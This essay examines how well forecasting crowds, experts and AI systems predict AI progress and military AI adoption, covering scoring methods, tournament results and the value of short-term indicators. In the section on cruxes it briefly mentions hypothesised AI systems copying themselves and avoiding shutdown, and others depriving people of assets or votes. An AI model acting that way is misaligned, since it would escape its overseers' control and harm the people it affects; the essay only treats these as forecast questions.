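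The effect could be large. Suppose the crowd's average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.15 on the 298 scored questions. Its average across all 409 questions would be 0.19 if it had averaged 0.30 on the other 111, or 0.12 if it had averaged 0.05 on them. These numbers are invented because the archive's front page gives no average score for the crowd. The omissions probably make the crowd look more accurate overall than it was, since the shutdown removed long-range questions as a group, but without a list of the 111 this is a guess.

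### What the leaderboards measure

The archive's leaderboards rank forecasters by relative Brier score, so the crowd's own score is always zero, however good or bad its forecasts are.

Because the leaderboard uses relative scores, it can reward a forecaster much more for a bad forecast than for a good one. Suppose the crowd gives 90 percent to an event that does not happen, and one forecaster gives it 80 percent. Their Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.64, both terrible, but the forecaster gets a relative score of −0.17. On another event that does not happen, the crowd says 20 percent and the forecaster 10 percent. Their Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.01, both good, but the forecaster's relative score is only −0.03.

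When a forecaster and the crowd agree, the relative score contains almost no information about accuracy. One participant scored −0.0002 on whether OpenAI would release GPT-5 to the public in 2023, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative. OpenAI did not, but the score would have been about the same whether the participant and the crowd had both thought a release unlikely or had both been confident of one.

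The rankings aren't very good evidence of individual skill either. On the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Artificial Intelligence* leaderboard for autumn 2024, 12 of the top 20 people had answered only one question, and only two had answered more than five. The leader scored −0.93 from 21 questions. If that is a sum, the leader beat the crowd by about 0.04 per question. The person in third place scored −0.76 from one question, which could easily have been luck.

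### Pros against the crowd

In December 2024 RAND reported that its pro forecasters had consistently beaten the crowd during that year's season. Its evidence was a chart of the 50 pros' cumulative relative Brier score as a team (lower is better), which fell as questions resolved (RAND Forecasting Initiative). Because the score was cumulative, a small advantage repeated over many questions could produce a steady fall. An advantage of 0.02 per question, for example, would bring the total to −2 after 100 questions.

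The claim is plausible. In the final season of ACE, *Crowd Prediction Systems* found that small groups of elite forecasters beat ordinary crowds three times their size, both in polls and in markets. The researchers had used earlier seasons to choose the elite, so the result did not come just from picking the winners afterwards. RAND's comparison may understate its pros' skill, because the crowd presumably included them.

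But RAND also assigned its pros monthly topics and gave them meetings with subject experts. Part of their advantage may have come from better information or more frequent updates rather than better judgement. Like the leaderboards, the chart could not show whether either group was accurate in absolute terms, so the pros could have beaten a crowd that was no better than chance.

### Nine questions with known answers

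The scored questions allow a small, direct check of the crowd's accuracy. The nine below concern Pentagon AI research, chip controls or the chip trade with China, and the crowd's final probabilities and the outcome are known for each. They are not a random sample of the archive, which contains other AI questions. Brier scores here run from 0 to 2. The last column shows the score for assigning equal probability to every answer.

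| Question | Outcome | Crowd's final probability for the outcome | Crowd's Brier score | Equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker SMIC on the US Entity List by 14 October 2020 | No | 82% | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Pentagon AI research contracts, July to December 2020 | $400–500 million | 35% | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| How many of five Chinese chipmakers face new US controls in 2021 | None | 64% | 0.20 | 0.67 |
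| Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment, 2021 | $40–50 billion | 13% | 1.05 | 0.80 |
| Top equipment makers' share of revenue from China, 2021 | 25–30% | 44% | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| Chinese chip imports, 2022 | Over $410 billion | 36% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| US chip exports to China, 2022 | $8.5–10 billion | 71% | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| Countries joining US chip controls by March 2023 (average of four options) | Japan and the Netherlands | 61% | 0.52 | 0.50 |
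| New or wider US controls on AI chips, cloud access or model weights in 2025 | No | 95% | 0.01 | 0.50 |

The crowd's average score was 0.40, compared with 0.69 for equal odds, and the crowd beat equal odds on seven of the nine questions. That is clearly better than chance, but equal odds are easy to beat. Without the two 2022 questions, which stayed open until the year was over, the crowd averaged 0.41 and equal odds averaged 0.65.

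Three of the crowd's four best scores came from questions where the United States did not impose new controls within the window. A forecaster who always predicted no change would have got all three exactly right. On the question about allied countries, where two governments did act, the crowd scored slightly worse than if it had given every outcome a 50 percent chance. These nine questions therefore provide little evidence that the crowd could predict a policy change.

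The SMIC question also shows how much the result depends on the deadline. In early September 2020, a Pentagon representative said the government was considering adding the company to the Entity List. The crowd's final forecast was 18 percent, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The deadline passed without a listing, but the United States listed SMIC that December.

### Were Metaculus' AI forecasts "near chance"?

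In early 2023 a critic claimed that Metaculus' accuracy on yes/no questions about AI was "near chance". The critic based this on a Brier score of 0.237, barely better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50 percent. Metaculus replied that the figure came from a small subset, and published results for all its resolved AI questions, 64 with yes/no answers and 88 with numerical ones.

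| Forecast | Yes/no questions (Brier score) | Numerical questions (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the community's forecasts | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus' own weighted forecast | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

CRPS, the continuous ranked probability score, works like an average of many Brier scores. A forecast of next year's chip sales, for instance, implies a probability that sales will be below $100 billion, another that they will be below $110 billion, and so on. CRPS averages the squared errors of all these probabilities. The baseline forecast on numerical questions spreads probability evenly over the permitted range.

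Metaculus mainly argued that even a perfect forecaster can't expect a low Brier score on uncertain events. The best possible expected score, p(1 − p), is above 0.207 whenever the true chance p is between about 30 and 70 percent. Metaculus also ran a simulation that assumed its average forecast on each question was exactly the true probability, and the score was still worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

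The reply refutes the claim that the forecasts were near chance, at least for the full set of questions. The community's error was 17 percent below the baseline on yes/no questions and 44 percent below it on numerical ones. Metaculus also averaged scores over the whole time each question was open, which is a harder test than scoring only the final forecasts, as in the table of nine questions.

The baselines were weak, however. If 29 percent of the yes/no questions had resolved "yes", someone who answered 29 percent every time would have scored about 0.206, as good as the community's score. Nobody knows that share in advance, but experienced forecasters know that most of the dramatic events these sites ask about don't happen. On numerical questions, the baseline is easy to beat if the permitted range includes many implausible values.

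The simulation does not show that the forecasts were well calibrated either. Metaculus acknowledged this and concluded only that it lacked the data to reject perfect calibration. With 64 questions, many kinds of poor calibration would also be hard to reject. People who worked for Metaculus did the analysis, but outsiders can repeat the analysis because the forecasts are available through Metaculus's public data interface.

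The questions also covered much more than technical progress, including company strategies, AI laws and export bans. Metaculus pointed out that a good average across all of these topics does not guarantee accuracy on any one of them.

### The AI Progress tournament

In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned a more focused set of questions, the Metaculus AI Progress tournament, with prize money to encourage careful forecasts. Its 111 questions had horizons from six months to more than six years and covered AI benchmark scores, computing power, the number of research papers and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 questions that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023, using Metaculus' weighted forecast at the time each question closed.

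Prieto looked for bias by checking where each answer fell in the range of values the forecasters had thought possible. If the forecasts were unbiased, about a tenth of the answers should fall below the forecasts' 10th percentile, half below the 50th, and so on. The 69 answers together fitted this pattern, so there was no sign of overall bias.

This was because errors in different categories cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of papers. They also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, but by too little to rule out chance. Forecasts that were too high were often much too high, with more outcomes falling below the forecasts' 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th.

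AI may have been improving faster than people expected on well-defined tests, while its use and the attention it received lagged behind. Prieto considered this interpretation but doubted the measures. One computing question, for example, was about the world's 500 largest supercomputers, which mostly ran scientific simulations at the time. The number of papers over six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Most of the answers also came in before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

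The forecasts on the AI questions were only a little better than chance. About 70 percent of them scored better than a forecast that spread probability evenly over the permitted range. Their average logarithmic score (higher is better) was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. The AI questions may have been harder, or forecasters may have put less effort into them despite the prizes.

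An earlier set of Metaculus questions about AI drew top forecasters and AI safety experts. They scored 1.77 on the 11 numerical questions that resolved, much better than the tournament's 0.70. The two sets of questions were different, so it is unclear whether better forecasters or easier questions explain the gap. Within the tournament, accuracy did not improve with more forecasters. Each question had between 25 and 100 of them, probably enough that adding more made little difference.

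Prieto also found that forecasts were no less accurate when the answer came around two years after a question closed than when it came less than a year after.

The 169 superforecasters and domain experts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made a similar error on benchmarks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given a 9.3 percent chance, and domain experts 21.4 percent, to the result AI reached on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. Across the 38 questions that had resolved, on AI and other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple extrapolation of the trend.

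### Do errors on defence run the same way?

The few available results suggest that crowds tend to overestimate how quickly armed forces adopt AI, even if they underestimate AI progress. On Foretell's 2020 question about Pentagon AI grants, the crowd's forecast was more than double the recorded figure, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The crowd also expected about twice as many successful prototypes from the Defense Innovation Unit in fiscal 2023 as there were. Its forecast for AI research contracts was about right.

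Crowds also gave a 17 percent chance to an acknowledged American drone killing and a 38 percent chance to an assassination by autonomous weapon. Neither event came to light by the deadline, but that is not evidence that the crowds overestimated the chances. If both probabilities were right and the events were independent, there was a 51 percent chance (0.83 × 0.62) that neither would happen.

Adoption is likely to lag behind capability because a new model can raise a benchmark score within days of its release, while a weapon needs a budget, a contract, testing and training. Forecasters who expect capability to turn quickly into purchases would therefore tend to underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate procurement. Prieto's results on benchmarks and economic indicators may show the same pattern in civilian life.

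But the pattern could also come from how outcomes are measured. Benchmark results are public almost immediately, whereas grants can reach a database months late, and a secret weapon may never appear in the evidence. Some correct forecasts of adoption would then look like overestimates.

Federal obligations on AI contracts later grew many times over in the Brookings counts. No crowd had forecast that series, so the growth can't count as a forecasting error, but anyone who had concluded from the 2020 grants figure that crowds overestimate military adoption would have been poorly prepared for that growth. The evidence on benchmarks comes from two tournaments and is consistent across them, but the evidence on defence is one spending figure and a count of prototypes, which is too little to establish a tendency.

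### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now match the best human forecasters on the kinds of questions these platforms usually ask. Metaculus tests this by giving a team of ten pros and a team of the ten best bots the same questions. It hides the pros' forecasts so the bots can't copy them. On yes/no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The scores below come from Wilson. Zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the pros were more accurate.

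| Season | Bot team's average score against the pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference between the pro and bot teams was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear in more than nine seasons out of ten, though the result does not prove that they are equal. In spring, when the teams shared 99 questions, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference was −4.87 to 2.37, according to Metaculus. The pros did better on 64 percent of those questions, but the bots often won by larger margins.

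Individual pros have kept more of a lead over the bots. Nine of the ten pros beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. All 274 summer bots together scored −12.08 against the pros, far worse than the best ten bots. Adding weak forecasters does not help if they make the same errors.

The other main comparison is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half of its questions, such as whether a share price will be higher on a certain date, come from databases. The rest come from forecasting platforms, including Metaculus and, until it closed, the RAND initiative. In October 2025 the best AI model had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. The institute projected that AI would catch up in late 2026.

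By July 2026, slightly sooner than expected, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from forecasting platforms, which more often need judgement about one-off events, scoring 76.6 to their 75.6 on 11 August. On this scale, 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess, according to Epoch AI.

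Good Judgment, the company behind Good Judgment Open, objected in *Not So Fast* that AI systems that keep improving are being compared with a fixed human score from 2024. The company sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is fair. Only 39 superforecasters took part, on a single day in July 2024, and only 57 of their platform questions had resolved by August 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged the problem and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

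Both sides also had help from other forecasters. Competitors on the main leaderboard can see the price or crowd forecast from the platform that supplied the question, as the superforecasters could in 2024. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculated that copying this number would score 70.9. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters did significantly better when each entry was tested alone, and neither result remained significant after correcting for running 527 tests.

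ForecastBench runs its own baseline models with and without the crowd's forecast from the platform. Their median score was 51.5 without it, barely better than guessing, and 68.1 with it. Most of these models' apparent skill on the platform's questions therefore came from crowds that had already forecast the same events. Cassi's system scored higher than the copied crowd forecast, which suggests that it added something of its own.

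AI systems have also done well in open competition. In August they held five of the top ten places, including first, in Metaculus' summer tournament. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) considers such results closer to an exhibition than a strict test, but had doubted a year earlier that AI could compete at all. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, and thinks their main advantage is how much research they can do. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. A similar system could presumably read Chinese military tenders or Japanese scramble reports for much less than a team of analysts would cost.

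Neither comparison has a separate published result for military AI. Metaculus' spring questions came from 17 categories, including AI, geopolitics and nuclear risks, so the 99 shared questions average about six per category. All 99 resolved within a few months.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) argues that researchers now need to find out how quickly this accuracy declines on less conventional questions, starting with conditional ones. In an afternoon, an AI system could estimate the Pentagon's use of start-ups under dozens of sets of contracting rules, which no volunteer crowd would do. But the Pentagon would adopt only one set, so nobody could score the other forecasts.

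## Whether short-term questions can inform views on transformative military AI

Most of the forecasts that these platforms have scored concern events within a year or two. A navy ordering submarines that will serve into the 2060s needs to know something much larger: whether AI will change the military balance between the great powers, and roughly when. No platform can score a forecast on that in time to help. Short-term questions might stand in for it if four claims are true:

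1. People with rival views of the pace of military AI expect different things to happen in the next few years.
2. Somebody can measure those things.
3. Crowds forecast them well.
4. What happens in the next few years is evidence about what happens later.

An official who accepts all four claims can use today's crowd forecasts to adjust the odds of the rival views. If the official is willing to wait for the events themselves, the crowd does not need to be accurate, but the official must still accept the other three claims.

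### What an indicator is worth

Suppose an official gives even odds to a fast view, on which AI transforms warfare within ten years, and a slow view, on which it does not. Some event next year has a 60 percent chance if the fast view is right and a 40 percent chance if the slow view is right. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the event on the fast view ÷ chance on the slow view)

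The ratio here is 1.5. If the event happens, even odds that the fast view is right become 3 to 2, or a 60 percent chance. If it does not happen, the chance falls from 50 to 40 percent.

Ten such events would be much stronger evidence, provided they were independent, meaning that under either view the outcome of one event does not change the probability of the others. If all ten happened, the odds would be 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, which would be nearly conclusive. But even if the fast view is right, all ten happen less than 1 percent of the time, and the typical result is six events and four non-events. Each non-event cancels out an event, leaving odds of 1.5 squared, or 2.25 to 1. The official would need about 50 independent indicators for the typical result, 30 events and 20 non-events, to reach 58 to 1.

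Now suppose that all ten indicators, such as contracts, grants, prototypes and new staff, depend entirely on the defence budget. If Congress passes a large budget, all ten happen, and otherwise none do. Together they provide no more evidence than one indicator, so the official should still be only 60 percent sure. Multiplying the ratios as if the indicators were independent would wrongly raise that to 98 percent.

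In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues looked for events before 2030 that would bear on whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. They presumed that the events were related but did not know how closely, so they could not work out how people should respond to a combination of outcomes.

As in the example of a clash between China and Japan, a crowd forecast is worth less than an outcome. If the crowd gives the event 60 percent and the official accepts that, the probability of the fast view becomes

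0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

A crowd forecast of 90 percent would raise the official's probability for the fast view to 58 percent, and one of 50 percent, which the official already expected, would not change it. Learning the outcome would move that probability ten points up or down, while a forecast of 60 percent moves it two points. But the forecast is available a year earlier, which may matter if a decision is due. The calculation also assumes that the forecast is evidence about the pace of military AI only because it is evidence about the event. If the forecasters chose 60 percent because they already held the fast view, the official is partly learning their opinion on the larger question.

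### Do rival views predict different events?

Experts disagree about how much AI will change warfare. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) sets out several positions. Miles Brundage forecasts that by 2027 AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer tasks, and that it will greatly lower the barriers to cyber warfare and biological weapons. James Fearon argues that nuclear powers will remain vulnerable to one another even with very advanced AI. He says no state could realistically test a plan to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once, and the enemy could use decoys, cut its systems off from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb.

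Fearon could accept Brundage's date and still expect nuclear deterrence to hold, so a question about what AI can do in 2027 would not distinguish their views. They disagree about how AI would affect the military balance, which is a factor disagreement in Page's terms.

A retired procurement officer and an AI researcher might instead disagree about the pace. The officer expects slow adoption because a new weapon needs money, testing, training and doctrine (official guidance on how forces fight) before it changes much. The researcher expects a sudden change once AI can automate AI research, because years of progress might then take months. Fist, Khan and colleagues find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, so the researcher's view is not fringe.

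A military officer who thinks the Pentagon changes slowly and a researcher who expects an AI breakthrough may well give the same forecast of the Pentagon's AI spending next year. The Pentagon starts work on a budget long before it spends the money, so a breakthrough next summer would barely affect it. The officer expects steady growth because the institution is slow, and the researcher expects it because the breakthrough has not come yet. If both views give the outcome the same probability, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1, and even a perfect crowd forecast would not help us judge which of them is right.

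Rosenberg and colleagues have shown how hard it is to find better questions. In spring 2023 they brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of discussion. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. The researchers asked them to find cruxes, which are events by about 2030 that would change their estimates of the risk from AI by 2100. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI models, or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between the estimates of a typical sceptic and worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5 percent. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which are popular subjects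 on forecasting platforms, did not seem to be strong cruxes.

The researchers pointed out that this is partly to be expected. If a single question about the next few years could resolve most of a disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less to begin with.

But better questions exist. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 AI experts and superforecasters and turned their answers into 75 questions. They measured each question's value of information, which is how much its answer can be expected to change someone's forecast of the final outcome. A question has little value by this measure if it concerns an event that would change the forecast greatly but almost certainly won't happen, or one that is likely but wouldn't change the forecast.

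Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. But the popular questions were a very low base, the best having only 0.28 percent of the maximum possible value. The best 2030 question from the interviews had 3.55 percent. It was about AI systems depriving many people of something important, for example by freezing their assets or keeping them from voting. Only eight superforecasters rated the questions, and most of them were sceptical about the risk.

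Both studies were about human extinction or collapse by 2100. The military balance in 2035 is much closer, so events in the next three years should bear on it more strongly, but neither study tested this.

### Three questions that would separate the officer and the researcher

At a forum in the US Capitol in September 2025, policymakers discussed which warning signs might show that AI was becoming more general and autonomous, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026). For officers and researchers, the useful questions are about the steps between a breakthrough in AI research and a change in military strength.

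A platform could ask whether a controlled test will show, by the end of 2029, that AI makes research teams at a leading AI company at least five times as fast. *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* (Anderson-Samways and Delaney) describes a suitable test for a tenfold speed-up. Some teams would work for ten weeks without recent AI and others for one week with it, and judges would rate the results without knowing which teams had used it. For a fivefold speed-up, the teams without recent AI would get five weeks. The platform should name in advance the evaluators and a panel of experts to decide the answer if no company runs the test.

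A "no" would count heavily against the researcher's theory, while either answer is compatible with the officer's view. Suppose the event has a 90 percent chance if the researcher is right and a 50 percent chance if the officer is right. Starting from even odds, a "yes" would raise the probability that the researcher is right to 64 percent, but a "no" would cut it to 17 percent. Questions like this are mainly useful for providing evidence against a view.

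The officer's theory is about delay, so a second question could be whether most of the AI systems that US combat units receive in 2029 will arrive within six months of the contract. The officer would think this very unlikely. The researcher would give it a much better chance, expecting the armed forces to shorten their procedures once they see how fast the technology is moving. GAO, the audit office of Congress, could examine the records, including classified ones, and publish a single percentage. Congress would have to order the audit before the forecasting began, and the rules would have to specify whether a software update counts as a new system.

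The third question, on fighting power, is whether a force that follows plans made mainly by AI will beat an equal force with human planners in most rounds of a large US exercise by the end of 2029. The researcher might expect the AI side to win easily. The officer might expect commanders to refuse to hand over the planning, or the plans to fail when real units tried to carry them out. The officer's two reasons for a "no" are different, so the platform should ask separately whether the exercise will take place and, if it does, which side will win. A panel of retired officers with security clearances could report only the two answers.

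### Can anyone measure the events?

Answering two of these three questions requires access to secret records, and answering the other requires a company to cooperate in an expensive experiment. This is the main difficulty with the claim that the events are measurable. Budgets and visa counts are easy to look up, but people with rival views tend to make similar forecasts about them. The events they would forecast differently are often secret, or too new for anyone to be collecting data on them.

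Appointing judges can make almost any vague question usable. Luke Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Open Philanthropy, 2019) gives the example of a Metaculus question on whether two groups would produce fairly convincing evidence for a new kind of nuclear reaction by the end of 2018. "Fairly convincing" has no exact definition, so the page named two people to decide and three physicists to vote if those two disagreed. But appointing judges is often too expensive, and forecasters then have to predict the judges' behavior as well as the event, including the chance that a judge will be unwilling or unable to decide.

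Measurements also become less reliable over longer horizons. Muehlhauser cites a 1967 forecast that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. When researchers checked it, they found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over. Even population figures can be hard to check, so counts of AI systems will be too. A three-year question is less likely to have this problem, although Foretell lost its data on Pentagon AI contracts in much less time.

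Platforms could therefore measure some of the events that matter, but only a few at a time and with the government's cooperation. The official would need roughly 50 such questions if the answer to each favored one view over another by only 60 to 40, and nobody is likely to pay for that many. Each question would have to provide much stronger evidence.

### Can crowds forecast them?

Crowds have a reasonable record on questions about the next year or so, but several of their best scores came from cases where nothing changed. That record is therefore weaker evidence that they can forecast the changes that would reveal a sudden acceleration.

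An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 percent chance and domain experts 8.6 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. On four measures of AI progress, including the olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent and experts 24.6 percent.

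The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million and 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, respectively, but the total was 0.01 million. AI benchmarks, where they had underestimated progress, depended on better software, whereas these climate technologies depended on factories and customers. Transformative military AI would need all three, so a crowd that corrected for its mistake about benchmarks could still misjudge progress on weapons.

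The outcomes are still useful even though the forecasts were poor. Both groups recorded their probabilities, so we can calculate how strongly the results favoured one group's expectations over the other's. The olympiad result was 3.7 times as likely on the experts' forecast as on the superforecasters' (8.6 ÷ 2.3). The ratios for the other three measures, all tests of language models, were 2.3, 3.5 and 2.2. Multiplying all four gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. But all four results reflect the same general improvement in AI models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, and the fair ratio is probably nearer to 4 to 1 than to 65 to 1.

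Officials who must decide now need accurate crowd forecasts more than those who can wait for outcomes, but crowds have a poor record of forecasting sudden advances in AI.

### Does the near term tell us about the long term?

The researcher expects the years before the change to look ordinary, so a quiet 2028 would be weak evidence for the officer's view. Even if the researcher were right, the officer would keep making better forecasts until the change happened.

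Past long-range forecasts might show whether anyone can predict that far ahead, but the evidence is thin. Muehlhauser searched for forecasts of ten years or more that somebody had checked, and found it difficult to learn much from them. Many were too vague to judge, such as a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so one who was right half the time might have been well calibrated or terribly overconfident. There was usually no simple baseline to compare the forecasts with, and often no plan to check them, which gave forecasters little reason to try hard.

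Open Philanthropy then paid for a study of more than 400 old forecasts, but the study mistakenly treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. For example, a 1975 forecast correctly described what a network of space antennas would consist of in 1985. The study marked this as wrong by 13 years because the antennas had already been in place in 1972.

The best data come from Tetlock's earlier research on expert political judgement. People often cite it to show that accuracy falls towards chance after about five years. Muehlhauser looked up the figures and found a smaller decline than expected. For forecasts of one or two years, the experts' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points. For longer forecasts, mostly of three to five years, the difference was about 16 points. The experts' ability to tell likely events from unlikely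 ones was low to start with and fell more, from explaining about 16 percent of the variation in outcomes to about 13 percent.

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997 for the following 5, 10 and 25 years. The forecasts covered which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons and, in 1997 only, which borders would change. The table gives the average Brier scores over the three horizons.

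| Subject | Specialists | Non-specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Countries acquiring nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border changes and secessions | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation beat both the non-specialists and a forecast based on how often such changes occurred. Specialists in borders had no advantage over non-specialists. The samples were small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country. They had to choose either 0 or 10 percent for unlikely events, and 65 percent of their answers were zero.

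The researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a chance of being right. If military AI also changes slowly, as the officer believes, knowledge of how armed forces buy and use equipment should help people forecast it many years ahead. The researcher believes it does not change slowly. The study is therefore encouraging about long-range forecasts of military AI only if we already accept the officer's view.

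Some of the forecasts from 1997 also show how a calm period can make people who expect calm look better at forecasting than they are. The proliferation specialists gave a 5 percent chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13 percent. No such attack occurred, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if there had been a nuclear war in those ten years, the specialists' average score on the 10- and 25-year questions would have been worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the others. The same doubt would apply to the officer's good record in quiet years.

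The persuasion tournament tested the connection between near-term skill and long-term views more directly. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither the specialists nor the superforecasters substantially changed the other side's views during four months of discussion. The organisers hoped that short-term results would show whose long-term estimates deserved more trust. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' accuracy on those 38 and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero.

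A government therefore can't just adopt the view of 2100 held by the people who best forecast 2024. But near-term events can still be evidence about the long term, because this result is only about forecasters. Even if good and bad forecasters hold the same range of long-term views, a near-term event can be much more likely if one of those views is right than if another is.

Short-term questions are most informative about a later change when that change requires the earlier event. If AI is to transform the military balance by 2032, armed forces will probably need to have the systems by about 2030. If they don't, the chance of a transformation by 2032 falls sharply, whatever one expects by 2050. Questions about 2030 will do little to resolve the longer-range disagreement that Rosenberg and colleagues found. Both the worried and the sceptical participants in their study thought it very likely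 that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But when asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median worried participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

Short-term questions can inform views about the few years just after they resolve. They provide little evidence about later decades, and at most can occasionally rule out a view that firmly predicted a development too early.

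### Asking about 2035 directly

The alternative to using indicators is to ask people directly for the probability of the outcome. Anderson-Samways and Delaney did this in a 2025 study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They asked whether the US government would lead the development of very advanced AI, which they defined as a system that makes research on AI algorithms ten times as fast.

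Participants were asked to assume that such a system first appears in the United States by the end of 2035 and to estimate the probability that a government-led project built and acquired it. The government would count as leading the project only if it both decided when to start and stop development and acquired the finished model for its own use.

Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy answered during a three-hour online workshop. They wrote down estimates, saw one another's reasons, looked at historical data, discussed their disagreements and then revised. The average was 34 percent, with 28 percent from the forecasters and 40 percent from the experts. They divided it among five kinds of project:

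| Kind of project | Probability |
|---|---|
| Government-led consortium of several laboratories | 14% |
| One private company under contract | 9% |
| Government laboratory | 4% |
| Company nationalised partway through | 4% |
| Company legally compelled to build the system | 3% |

Participants gave an average 46 percent chance that the Pentagon or an intelligence agency would control the project if the government led it. Multiplying this by the average probability they gave for government leadership yields roughly a 16 percent chance of a military or intelligence project.

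Anderson-Samways and Delaney also gathered 35 past American innovations to guide the forecasts. The government had led 78 percent of the very expensive projects but only 23 percent of the notable AI systems. Weighting all five categories of innovation equally gave an estimate of 59 percent. Eight of the 11 participants raised their forecasts because of these data, but the group's final average remained far below 59 percent. Participants thought the government would prefer to leave development to companies, or that the system would arrive before the government could organise a project. The main argument for a higher forecast was the threat of China catching up with or overtaking the United States.

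The strict definition makes the result hard to use. If a company built the system on its own and the Pentagon acquired a copy the next day, the answer would be "no". Several participants thought the government was more likely to acquire a system after somebody else had built it. The 66 percent chance of "no" therefore includes futures in which the military has the most advanced AI in the world almost immediately.

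The participants were also very unsure. Their average 90 percent interval ran from 11 to 61 percent. Anderson-Samways and Delaney defined this interval as the range that would probably contain the forecast of a perfectly rational person with all available information. It was no narrower after the discussion, and the initial forecasts accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the final ones. The authors recommended preparing for both government and private development, which would also have been sensible if the average forecast had been 20 or 50 percent.

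### Estimating nuclear escalation

The disagreements were far larger when the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace asked experts about nuclear war. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025) describes three 2024 workshops on US conflicts with North Korea, Russia and China. In each workshop, participants including nuclear experts, country specialists and skilled forecasters considered four imaginary crises, all set in 2029 and beginning with 25 deaths.

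Participants estimated the chance that a crisis would rise from each level to the next. The levels were the initial crisis, 100 more deaths, an alert of the adversary's nuclear forces, the adversary's use of a nuclear weapon in the region, American nuclear use, and a nuclear attack on a US state. Participants could also add direct jumps between levels. Multiplying the probabilities along each route and adding up the routes gave the chance of an all-out war.

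For one crisis with China, participants' highest and lowest estimates of the chance of all-out war differed by 20 orders of magnitude. If the crisis happened once a second, all-out war would start after about 11 seconds on average by one participant's estimate, and after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's.

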